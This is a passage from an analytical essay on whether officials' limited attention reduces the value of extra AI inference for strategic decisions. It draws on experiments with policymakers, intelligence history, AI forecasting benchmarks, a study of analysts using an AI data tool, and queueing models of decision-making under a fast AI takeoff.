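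Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw some results, and then assigned probabilities again. The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, even though they knew less about the programmes.

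Participants as a whole changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise a result was, although this second bias is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six studies a typical participant would have a 95 per cent range 2.2 points wide, when the evidence justified one of 3.2. If a seventh study were as precise as an ideal reader's belief after the first six, the ideal reader would give it a weight of a half. The overconfident reader would give it about a third, even if they updated correctly from then on. Time spent on early studies therefore makes later ones less useful to such a reader.

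Officials' unwillingness to change their minds is probably not the main obstacle, though. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues gave 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. The officials could trade tickets for the results of a study on early childhood programmes, and on average they gave up about $36 worth. Most changed their estimates after seeing the results, but about a quarter did not. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that the officials discounted bad news, which conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's finding. The two teams studied different programmes and measured beliefs differently, so it is unclear which result would apply to a minister.

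In both experiments the participants had already agreed to look at the evidence. Vivalt and Coville say that more senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like those in their sample. A minister who lacks the attention to read the original study can therefore absorb the biases of the people who give the briefing.

Neither team tested what happens when acting on the evidence would hurt the person reading it. Rewording a tax reminder, for example, doesn't put anyone's election at risk. The best evidence on that kind of conflict of interest comes from the history of war and intelligence.

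### Betts on the people who use intelligence

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that governments cannot prevent intelligence failures by reorganising, because the major ones are due mainly to the psychology of leaders and much less to analysts who missed something. In his view, authorities "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He made the same argument in a later book, quoted in a CIA review: "Failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence." One of the documents he cites is a memorandum on Vietnam that George Ball, then a senior State Department official, wrote in October 1964. *The Atlantic* published it eight years later under the heading "The Prophecy the President Rejected".

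If leaders hear correct estimates and dismiss them, something other than a shortage of attention stops them from using intelligence. But Betts returns to the lack of time when he discusses remedies. Reformers wanted officials with opposing views to argue in front of the leader, or somebody to act as devil's advocate. Betts objected that some of these reforms were impractical because leaders lacked the time, and that others created new problems while solving old ones. He added that even as a junior member of the National Security Council's staff, he had never had time to read all the analysis relevant to his work.

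The war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, is a good test of Betts's thesis because his notes discuss it. There were plenty of warning signs, but decision-makers disregarded them because they contradicted finished intelligence, the analysts' considered judgement, which played down the chance of war. Israel's high command had thought an attack more likely in May than it did in October, but none came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, was proved wrong. According to Michael Handel, a scholar Betts cites, Elazar lost so much credibility that he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

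This fits Betts's view that the problem is seldom a lack of data. It fits badly with the idea that the users of intelligence are usually to blame, since here they believed their analysts, who were wrong. Israel's leaders might have avoided this mistake by spending ten more hours on the raw reports, but the same time spent on the finished reports would have made them more confident in it. In the Cyprus crisis the following year, however, a US Senate committee found that American decision-makers contributed to the failure by concentrating on the latest raw reports and neglecting the finished analysis.

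Betts's argument also relies heavily on failures. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) takes from Betts the claim that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. But alarming signals also appear when no war follows. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and boasted of having been wrong only twice. Leaders who dismiss most warnings will usually be right, so dismissing a correct one is weak evidence of bad motives or a closed mind.

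### Forecasts that took seconds to read

If attention were the main obstacle, forecasts should have spread through governments faster than any other kind of analysis, because a forecast such as "35 per cent by March" takes a second or two to read, while a briefing paper takes ten minutes.

Governments have had many chances to use prediction markets and forecasting tournaments. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a market for trading on events in the Middle East, but cancelled it almost as soon as two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. From 2011 IARPA, the equivalent agency for intelligence research, ran a four-year forecasting tournament in which teams of selected amateurs did remarkably well. American intelligence agencies also had a classified prediction market for most of the 2010s, and the British government launched a forecasting platform for its own officials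 in 2020.

Even so, the US intelligence community's reporting has not systematically used such crowd forecasts, which are often more accurate than traditional intelligence analysis. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with national security professionals and identifies three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and a lack of knowledge about the platforms. Only the last looks much like a shortage of attention, since an hour's briefing might fix it. Bureaucratic politics is a matter of incentives. A platform that scores everyone's predictions could show that a senior analyst is less accurate than a junior one, and the senior analyst may have a say in whether to adopt it.

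The lack of interest in probabilities is harder to classify. An official can read a number quickly, but acting on it takes longer if nobody explains it, because the official has to work out what would change it and what to tell colleagues who disagree. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, titled a 2024 essay "The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting". If missing explanations are the problem, officials need more text than a bare forecast gives them, and reading it takes more of their attention.

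Outsiders have kept asking the agencies to change. In *Intelligence After Next*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, Stratman, Patel and Scannell urged them to adopt a large crowd forecasting platform. Turan, Hickman and Barrett made a similar case in *Collaborative Intelligence* (December 2024).

Lukas Finnveden offers a different explanation, which he calls a guess, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thinks habits such as attaching probabilities to important questions and keeping score are useful, but not useful enough for outsiders who have them to beat experienced professionals who don't. The professionals therefore face little pressure to change, and their culture changes slowly. He expects AI forecasting to be adopted more easily because people already measure AI systems numerically, so asking for probabilities and scoring them requires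 no change of culture. He also expects AI to eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that there will be strong incentives to switch to it.

His second reason is more convincing for companies than for governments. A hedge fund that ignores better forecasts loses money to its rivals, but a foreign ministry can ignore them for years without being replaced. His first reason is about the supply of probabilities, while Samotin and colleagues' interviews suggest a lack of demand. A minister who does not want a percentage from a panel of people may not want one from a machine either. Finnveden expected more friction in working with governments and leaned towards developing the tools elsewhere first. He also wanted AI companies to start their own forecasting efforts, partly because he especially wants their decisions to be well informed.

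In its more recent work on AI tools for reasoning, Forethought expects an impressive and legible track record to help forecasting tools spread considerably, but it gives no example of an official or an AI company that already relies on one. Public tournaments for forecasting bots, such as the series the forecasting site Metaculus was running in 2024, can build that track record, but they measure accuracy, not whether anyone uses the forecasts. A department that wrote down an AI system's probability before a decision and changed its plan when the probability moved would be better evidence of use.

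The results from American cities suggest that adding an AI forecast to a briefing the minister already gets every morning could speed this up. The extra line would probably have more effect than a new platform that somebody has to remember to open.

### Telling the explanations apart

Unread analysis looks much the same whatever the cause, but each explanation predicts something different about which analysis officials neglect, and when.

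| If the obstacle is | Officials would | They would use more analysis after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Neglect welcome and unwelcome findings alike, especially in busy weeks, and be unable to say what was in them | Somebody cleared their diary or booked a briefing |
| Incentives | Find time for convenient findings, and know the inconvenient ones but not act on them even in quiet weeks | An election, a new boss or a rule changed who pays for acting |
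| Inertia | Accept a finding but act on it only where a routine already exists | Somebody got the job of carrying it out |
| Distrust | Treat the same finding differently depending on its source | An audit or a public record of past accuracy |
| Prior belief | Read the analysis but hardly move, especially where they were already sure | Several precise studies pointed the same way |

Officials' own accounts are of limited help here. An official with a reason to avoid an awkward memo can spend the time on something else, then truthfully say there was no time to read it. Incentives often work by directing attention in this way, and from outside the result looks like overload.

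A more revealing test would be to watch what officials do when they gain time by accident. Suppose a minister's foreign trip is cancelled, leaving two free days. If attention was the constraint, some of the unread memos should change decisions, whether or not their conclusions suit the minister. If incentives were the constraint, the minister will read only the convenient memos or fill the time with meetings.

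The Brazilian figures show that more than one obstacle can matter at once. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came to the session, so the invitations raised adoption by about four percentage points. If every mayor had come and responded the same way, adoption would have risen by ten points, to about 42 per cent. Fully solving the attention problem would therefore have more than doubled the invitations' effect, but most towns would still not have adopted the letters.

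A proper experiment would free up time for randomly chosen officials, for example by lending each of them a deputy for a month, and send all the officials in the study both welcome and unwelcome analysis. It would need about 200 officials in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in use from 27 to 40 per cent. No cabinet is that large, so the researchers would have to study mayors, legislators or middle-ranking civil servants and hope that ministers behave the same way.

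## Why returns to inference fall when attention is fixed

If such an experiment found that officials use more analysis when they have more time, it would show that attention is a real constraint, but not how much another thousand hours of computing is worth to an official whose time stays the same. According to premise 4, the extra computing is worth very little. The mathematics of limited attention supports that premise less than one might expect, because most of the results depend on what the AI does with the extra compute.

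### Analysis and attention as complements

Economists call two inputs complements when neither can easily replace the other, as with lorries and drivers. If analysis and attention are like that, a simple formula for the quality of decisions is

*Y* = (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*H*)^(−1),

where *A* is the amount of analysis, *H* is human attention and *Y* is the quality of the decisions. On each scale, 1 is today's level.

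When *H* is held at 1, ten times as much analysis raises *Y* from 1 to 1.82, and unlimited analysis raises it to 2. The first tenfold increase brings 82 per cent of the gain that more analysis can bring, and a second takes *Y* only to 1.98. If an official who has ten times today's analysis instead doubles the time spent on it, *Y* rises from 1.82 to 3.33.

The ceiling of 2 depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. This formula uses 0.5. At 0.2, the ceiling would be 1.19. At 0.8, it would be 16, and a thousand times today's analysis would get only about halfway there. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Nobody seems to have estimated the elasticity for officials and strategic analysis, so anyone who picks 0.5 has assumed premise 4 without showing that it is true.

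The formula also does not specify whether inference adds to *A* or to *H*. If an AI system finds the right page and explains it well, an official may learn as much in one hour of reading as they otherwise would in two. This has the same effect as doubling *H*, even though the official has no more time to read than before.

### Rational inattention

The economist Christopher Sims developed a more exact theory of limited attention. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) traces the term "rational inattention" to a paper he published in 2003. In this theory, people can process only so much information, so it makes sense for them to process what is most useful to them and ignore the rest.

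Sims measured this capacity in bits, a unit from information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose an official has to set a cap on chip exports, and the harm grows with the square of the official's error. Before the official reads anything, the expected squared error is 100. If the official's uncertainty follows a bell curve, absorbing *κ* bits can at best reduce this to 100 × 2^(−2*κ*), which is 25 after one bit and 6.25 after two. Extra text doesn't reduce the error once the official's capacity is full.

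This calculation assumes that the analysis is perfect. In practice, even somebody who absorbed all of it would still make some error. If *R* is the expected squared error of that ideal reader, the official's own expected squared error is

*R* + (100 − *R*) × 2^(−2*κ*).

The first term is the limit on accuracy and the second is the limit on absorption. Suppose *R* is 40 and the official absorbs one bit. The expected error is then 40 + 60/4, or 55. If more inference halves *R* to 20, the error falls to 20 + 80/4, or 40, even though the official still absorbs one bit. Doubling the official's attention to two bits with the original analysis would reduce the error less, to 43.75.

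With one bit, the official gets three quarters of the benefit of any improvement in the analysis, whether it is the first or the last. Because attention is limited, even perfect analysis would leave an error of 25, but the limit does not make returns to better analysis diminish as the error falls toward 25. If returns to compute diminish in this model, it is because each further reduction in *R* takes more compute than the one before.

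This is a difficulty for premise 4, because rational inattention is the best-known formal theory of the limit that the attention argument relies on. But the theory makes a generous assumption, that the official receives the most informative message that will fit into the available bits. A stack of a thousand memos is not such a message. Somebody has to turn the analysis into one, and the official has to trust it.

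The number of bits a report conveys also has little to do with its word count. A single figure from a trusted source can change an official's view more than a 200-page report. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, points out that a long report can be full of information and still obscure the conditions on which its main recommendation depends. Hill also infers from Simon's work that as analysis gets cheaper, it becomes more important to decide what deserves attention and to check that the analysis addresses the right problem. Hill has not tested this theoretical argument.

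### Choosing four memos from a thousand

Suppose the official with a pile of memos on export controls now has only forty minutes, enough to read four. Each memo has some value to the decision, and a perfect selector gives the official the best four. How much does writing more memos help?

Suppose first that the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the AI system writes *n* memos, their values divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The best memo falls short of 1 by one gap, the second best by two, and so on. The best four together fall short of 4 by ten gaps, so their expected total is 4 − 10/(*n* + 1).

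The value of memos could instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most memos are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. For example, in a Pareto distribution with shape 2 and a minimum of 1, one memo in a hundred is worth more than 10, and one in ten thousand is worth more than 100.

| Memos written | Best four, even spread | Best four, heavy tail | Best single memo, heavy tail |
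|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 12.4 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 3.90 | 38.8 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 122.6 | 56.1 |

If the memos' values are spread evenly, the AI system should stop at about a hundred, because the next nine hundred add less than a tenth of the value of one good memo. With a heavy tail, the value of the best memo grows without a ceiling, roughly with the square root of the number written. Returns still diminish, since ten times as many memos make the best one only about three times as valuable. But if the number of memos grew 25-fold a year, the rate Forethought estimates for AI research effort, the best one would become about five times as valuable each year while the official still read only four.

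The value of memos on different subjects may well have a heavy tail, as the example of the World Bank report that reached Bill Gates suggests. The tail is probably thinner for a thousand memos on one question, because no memo can be worth more than the difference in value between the best choice and the one the official would have made anyway. Memos by the same model also tend to repeat each other, so the thousandth seldom contains a new idea. Using several models with different data would reduce the repetition.

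The table also assumes perfect selection. If somebody picks four memos at random, the official's expected total is 2 for the even spread and 8 for the heavy tail, however many memos the AI system writes. A fairly good selector would do better, but a larger pile gives it more chances to make a serious mistake. If its worst mistakes are bigger than the real differences between memos, it will often rank first the memo it has most overrated, and adding memos can make the choice worse.

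Current AI systems are not always good at this kind of selection. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had a system produce ten forecasts for each of 498 questions, then asked a language model to pick the best of each ten. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The model's picks scored 0.1191, hardly better than the 0.1199 of a single forecast without selection. Averaging the ten forecasts did better, at 0.1140. The model tended to give too much weight to outlying forecasts.

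Metaculus found a similar effect among bots built by different people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the top ten bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

### More pages or a better page

Instead of writing a thousand memos on the official's question, an AI could use the same compute to improve one short answer, as a chess engine does. If the engine recommends moving a knight to f5, the player can read this in a second, whether the engine searched for a second or an hour. The move from the longer search is usually at least as good, and it takes no more of the player's attention. Longer searches have diminishing returns in chess too, but the player's reading speed isn't the cause.

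*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways for a language model to use more inference. It can reason longer along one line, produce several complete answers and combine them by voting or checking, or search among partly finished answers. All three can end in a single answer of the same length. A person gets a pile of memos when the system produces many answers and leaves that person to combine them.

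AI forecasting already works much more like the chess engine than like the pile of memos. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents forecast 330 events from the first three months of 2026, using news articles that arrived day by day. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 processed 12.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is about 38,000 tokens per question, which would take a person roughly two hours to read. For each question, the agent gave at most five possible outcomes with a probability for each, which anyone can read in a few seconds.

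A policy official needs reasons as well as an answer, whereas a chess player can follow an engine's move without understanding it because engines have an overwhelming record against human grandmasters. A longer search may turn up more reasons, but one page can still be enough if it faithfully represents the analysis behind it.

Using extra inference to improve a page therefore keeps making it more valuable for as long as the analysis becomes more accurate, while using it to write more pages soon runs into the limit on how much readers can absorb.

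### How forecasts respond to more inference

Forecasting is the one part of strategic analysis where researchers can measure accuracy well. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

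Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the Metaculus contest, where professionals make new forecasts each season. The top bots trailed those professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by a statistically insignificant 0.26 in summer 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

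These results show how much AI forecasting has improved, but not how much of the improvement came from inference, because developers also trained better models in the meantime. To isolate the effect of inference, researchers have to keep the model the same and vary the amount of inference.

Alur and colleagues ran their system several times on each question and averaged the answers. The error fell sharply between one run and five, but only modestly between five and fifteen. The gains shrink because averaging *n* independent runs divides the part of the error that varies between runs by *n* and leaves the part common to every run unchanged. On the 498 questions, the error was 0.1182 for a single run and 0.1140 for the average of ten. If the runs were independent, these two figures imply that the error would be about 0.1135 with infinitely many runs. Five runs would achieve four fifths of the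 possible improvement over a single run, and ten runs would achieve nine tenths.

Some other uses of compute helped more. When the system could run its own web searches and follow up on what it found, its score improved from 0.1230 to 0.1140. Alur and colleagues also tried a supervising model that looked for disagreements among the ten forecasts, searched for facts to settle them and then revised the answer. This brought the score to 0.1125. A supervisor that reasoned over the ten forecasts without new searches scored 0.1168, worse than the simple average.

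Language models tend to give cautious probabilities, such as 60 per cent when the evidence justifies 85. Using a fixed formula to push all the averaged forecasts away from 50 per cent gave the largest gain relative to compute. The formula needed almost no computation and improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger improvement than averaging ten runs had produced.

Newer work finds the same levelling off when a model reasons for longer. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at each of its five reasoning settings. Accuracy rose up to the second-highest setting, and the highest brought no further gain. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds diminishing returns in every model family it covers that offers several settings, and accuracy sometimes falls at the highest one. GPT-5.5, for example, gained only 0.3 points on a test of difficult science questions between the second-highest and highest settings.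 Extra reasoning stopped helping early on tests that rely mainly on recall, but helped for longer on competition mathematics.

A better method can also replace extra reasoning. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5.4 on 90 prediction-market questions. One lets the model think and search freely, and the other makes it break each question into parts using a fixed structure. At the lowest reasoning setting, the free method became much less accurate, while the structured one lost little accuracy. The structured method was also more accurate at all three settings and used far fewer searches at the two higher ones.

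How quickly returns fall also depends on how good the model is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes three cases. A weak model mostly repeats its mistakes when it tries again, and a very strong one gets most answers right the first time. Extra inference helps most in between, when the model can find the right answer but doesn't do so reliably. A plateau measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the next. On the hardest strategic questions, even if a model now gains nothing from thinking longer, its successor might gain a lot.

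Gathering evidence seems to be the most useful extra work. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight recent models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026 and let them research each one in sources published before that date. Research improved the accuracy of all eight. Without research, the squared error of the most accurate model, GPT-6 Astra, was about 17 per cent lower than that of a constant 50 per cent forecast. With research, it was 31 per cent lower. Models that read more pages per question generally improved more. This is a correlation across only eight models, which differ in many other ways, but it fits Alur and colleagues' finding that search matters.

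Even so, GPT-6 Astra left more than two thirds of that error in place. On about a quarter of the questions, the models on average did worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, with or without research. Some of those failures came from bad judgement, such as preferring a specific rumour to a newer official statement. Others came from errors in the public record, as when every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend and more reading only turned up the same mistake. On the 54 questions that had a matching prediction market, the leading agents did about as well as the market price, so human traders with money at stake had not found much that the agents missed.

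The results for geopolitics, which are the most relevant to strategic analysis, are among the least encouraging. On average, research improved forecasts only a little, and in some cases it made them worse. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because coverage of geopolitics is largely commentary and competing predictions. An AI system that reads another thousand opinion pieces on relations with China may learn little about what China will do.

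Some of the information forecasters need does not exist yet. When Goel and colleagues stopped new articles from arriving during their simulation, GPT-5.5's final accuracy was 17.9 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent when the news kept coming. More reasoning over December's articles could not reveal what happened in February. When the answer depends on later events, the official may do better to wait a month, or to pay for new information from inspectors or a survey, than to buy more inference.

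Strategic advice also depends on conditional forecasts, which are harder to test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists them as a remaining challenge and gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. An official considering tighter export controls needs two such forecasts, one with the controls and one without. Only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. The levelling off that researchers have measured on ordinary questions may come earlier or later on conditional ones.

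A small gain in accuracy can also matter a lot or not at all. Suppose the official will tighten the controls if the chance of chips being diverted is above 30 per cent. A better forecast that moves the estimate from 60 to 65 per cent won't change the decision, but one that moves it from 28 to 33 per cent will. Extra inference is therefore most useful when the decision is close, and an AI system's first few runs often show whether it is.

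### Richer research and busier analysts

In all of these experiments, the AI system made the forecast without a person in between. Xue and colleagues studied what happened when a data company gave AI tools to financial analysts, who still made the forecasts themselves. Analysts at brokerages publish reports on companies and predict their earnings, so researchers can later check how accurate the predictions were.

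In December 2023 the data company FactSet launched Mercury, an AI assistant that answers questions in ordinary language from FactSet's financial data and turns the answers into charts and presentations. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra for it. Xue and colleagues collected American analysts' reports from January 2022 to October 2024 and kept 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covered. They compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period. They controlled for lasting differences between analysts and for conditions at each company and brokerage in each year.

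After the launch, the FactSet reports drew on 26 per cent more sources, covered 24 per cent more topics and used 21 per cent more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts covering the same company, by 0.157 standard deviations. That is about a third of the average forecast's lead in the sample, which was 0.435 on the same scale. The reports also prompted less trading.

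The loss of accuracy was concentrated among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. It was mostly insignificant among less busy analysts. The FactSet reports also contained more conflicting signals about earnings after the launch, and reports with more of these conflicts tended to have less accurate forecasts. Xue and colleagues conclude that Mercury made information easier to obtain but left analysts with more to check and reconcile.

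They then tested whether the information itself had become worse. They trained a simple machine-learning model to predict earnings from the signals in each report, the company's past results and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model was slightly more accurate than the analysts on average, and its accuracy on the FactSet reports did not fall after the launch, even in the busy groups. This suggests that the analysts could have made better use of the information they had.

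The comparison is less decisive because the model also had the company's accounts and the consensus forecast. If the model relied mainly on those, its accuracy would have held up even if the reports had become worse. A separate test helps to answer this objection, since positive and negative signals in the FactSet reports predicted later earnings about as well after the launch as before. Xue and colleagues also found no increase in repetition or difficult prose, and no sign that the fastest reports were the least accurate.

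The study's main weakness is that Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so the analysts who cited it after the launch were not exactly the same group as before. Reports citing rival data services showed no similar change, so an industry-wide trend probably doesn't explain the rise. Analysts may still have started using FactSet more when they were already struggling with a difficult forecast.

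If the finding is right, it is a stronger argument against producing more pages than premise 4 is. In the complements formula, extra analysis can never lower the quality of a decision, and Sims's rational reader ignores whatever isn't worth processing. The busy analysts apparently couldn't ignore the extra material without harm to their decisions, as Simon had feared for executives in the 1970s.

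Bertomeu and colleagues used Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT to measure the tool's effect on Italian analysts, and found that having it made their forecasts more accurate. Xue and colleagues think the results for ChatGPT and Mercury differ because ChatGPT mainly took over routine tasks, which freed attention, while Mercury gave analysts more to attend to. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two studies also differ in country, length and method. It suggests that tools for busy analysts should rank and reconcile conflicting signals before showing them, which would use more inference per report and give the analyst less to read.

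## What a fast takeoff does to the time for decisions

The analysts who did worse with FactSet's new tool were mostly those who followed many companies and had little time for each. According to premise 5, a fast takeoff would put everyone who makes important decisions in the same position, because they would have more decisions to make in less time.

### A century in ten years

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of the century from 1925 to 2025 all happening in the decade after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a 13-day confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles in Cuba, would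 last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers spent six days choosing their first public response, a naval blockade. If events had moved ten times as fast, they would have had about 14 hours. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

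If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a second version to show what happens when only technology speeds up. In it, the century still takes a hundred years, but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The official who had just under nine hours a week for strategic questions would then have 52 minutes a week.

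The missile crisis is an imperfect example because Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were equally slow, and each side spent much of the 13 days waiting for the other to think. A fast takeoff shortens deadlines only where something other than human deliberation sets them. In 1962 the deadline depended partly on building work at the missile sites, which robots might finish in a tenth of the time. A takeoff would probably shorten deadlines most for decisions about cyberattacks or a rival's next AI model, and least for talks between ministers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect mathematics and computer science to advance faster than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, so a medicines regulator might face less time pressure over the decade than a cybersecurity agency.

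Even the calmer agencies would have to work with institutions designed for slower change. At ten times the pace, a president's four-year term would cover forty years of technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect decisions to lag even with superintelligent advisers, partly because of fixed schedules like this. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not make this much faster. Societies would also have less chance to learn from their mistakes, which usually takes decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow AI down.

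### Decisions in a queue

The harm that acceleration does to an office depends on how close the office already is to its limit. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this:

average time to settle a decision = 1 / (*s* − *a*),

where *s* is the number of decisions the office can settle in a week and *a* is the number that arrive. Suppose an office can settle five a week, or one each working day. When four arrive each week, the average decision takes a week from arrival to settlement, although only one day of that is work. When 4.9 arrive, it takes ten weeks. Above five, the office falls ever further behind.

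The delay occurs because decisions arrive in clumps, some take much longer than others, and an office can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. If decisions came at even intervals and each took exactly a day, an office that received 4.9 a week would have no queue.

The formula assumes that decisions arrive at random and independently of each other, that the time each one needs also varies at random (many short, a few very long), and that a single person or body handles them one at a time and never drops any. In real offices, waits can be longer or shorter than the formula predicts. One crisis often sets off another, so decisions arrive in bigger clumps and wait longer. But offices also abandon minor matters, which shortens the wait for the rest, and they can handle urgent matters first, which shortens the wait for those and lengthens it for the others.

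An office close to its limit also takes years to reach these averages. If it starts with an empty in-tray and receives 4.9 decisions a week, it would have about 16 outstanding after a year, and a new decision would take a little over three weeks. A twelve-month takeoff would end long before delays reached ten weeks.

AI preparation changes *s*. If an AI system checks the facts and drafts each decision, the office may be able to settle 5.5 decisions a week instead of 5.

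| Decisions arriving per week | Average weeks to settle, at 5 a week | Average weeks to settle, at 5.5 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4.9 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | Backlog grows by 1 decision a week | Backlog grows by 1 decision every two weeks |

The same help saves half a working day per decision in an office that receives three decisions a week, and more than eight weeks per decision in one that receives 4.9. A takeoff that pushes offices towards their limit would therefore make inference that saves them time much more valuable. Premise 5 supports the attention argument only against analysis that gives people more to read.

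Time-saving preparation can't keep up with every increase, however. If a takeoff raised the number of decisions tenfold, from four a week to forty, the office would have to settle each in under an hour instead of a working day. AI would have to take over more than seven eighths of the work, and people might then be approving decisions rather than making them. A tenfold increase is probably too pessimistic, because budgets, appointments and elections follow the calendar. If half of the office's four weekly decisions are of that kind and only the other half increase tenfold, the office would face 22 a week and have a little under two hours for each.

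### Four layers of approval

Some decisions are slow because several people have to agree to them in turn. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that at Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee usually put together the case for a grant and persuaded a manager, who then persuaded somebody more senior. A grant could pass through two, three or sometimes four layers of approval.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the remaining parts allow. Amdahl's law applies equally well to an office:

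overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*),

where *h* is the share of the original time taken by steps that stay at human speed and *k* is the number of times faster that AI makes everything else. Suppose a grant takes six weeks to investigate and then a week at each of four layers. (Cotra gave no such figures.) The human share *h* is then 0.4. If AI makes the investigation a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes only about 2.5 times faster, and unlimited inference would hardly improve on this. The ten weeks can never become fewer than four.

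But a proposal spends most of those four weeks waiting. If each layer behaves like the office that settles five decisions a week and receives four, a proposal needs one day of work at each layer and waits for the other 16 working days. If clearer proposals let each layer settle ten a week, all four layers would take just over three working days. The whole process, including the faster investigation, would then be nearly 14 times faster than before.

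Faster investigation could also make approval slower, because staff who finish a case in hours will start more cases. If the number of proposals rises from 4 to 4.6 a week and the managers work no faster, each layer will eventually take two and a half weeks. The grant then takes ten weeks, as it did before anyone used AI.

People can hurry through these steps in an emergency. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them, and Open Philanthropy offered emergency funding. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in around six weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is less than five hours per grant, and Cotra couldn't look into any of them very deeply.

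That may be acceptable for small grants. Cotra thought a billion-dollar commitment to AI labour during a takeoff might need a different process, which Open Philanthropy had not yet worked out. She agreed that its leaders might well dither. Agreements between governments are harder still. AI systems might work out terms that would suit both the United States and China, and how to enforce them, but Cotra expects that people from both countries would probably still have to meet, agree on a deal and ratify it.

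Human approval would also slow the takeoff itself. Cotra argues that AI development can become extremely fast only if AI systems do most of the management, approval and review at AI companies. Premise 5 therefore depends on developers taking people out of these steps while governments leave them in. Armed forces face a similar choice. In 2026 an essay in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, argued that AI-enabled targeting will demand fast, complex decisions in conditions very poorly suited to direct human control. An army that acted on this argument would avoid the queue by dropping the requirement that people absorb the analysis first (premise 2).

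### Crises concentrate attention

Governments that normally take years over a policy sometimes change it within weeks, so an objector could say that a takeoff would itself draw the attention it needs. There is good evidence that policy moves in bursts. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) examined yearly changes in each category of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003. It found far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than in a bell curve, which is roughly the pattern to expect if policymakers continually adjusted each programme to all the available evidence.

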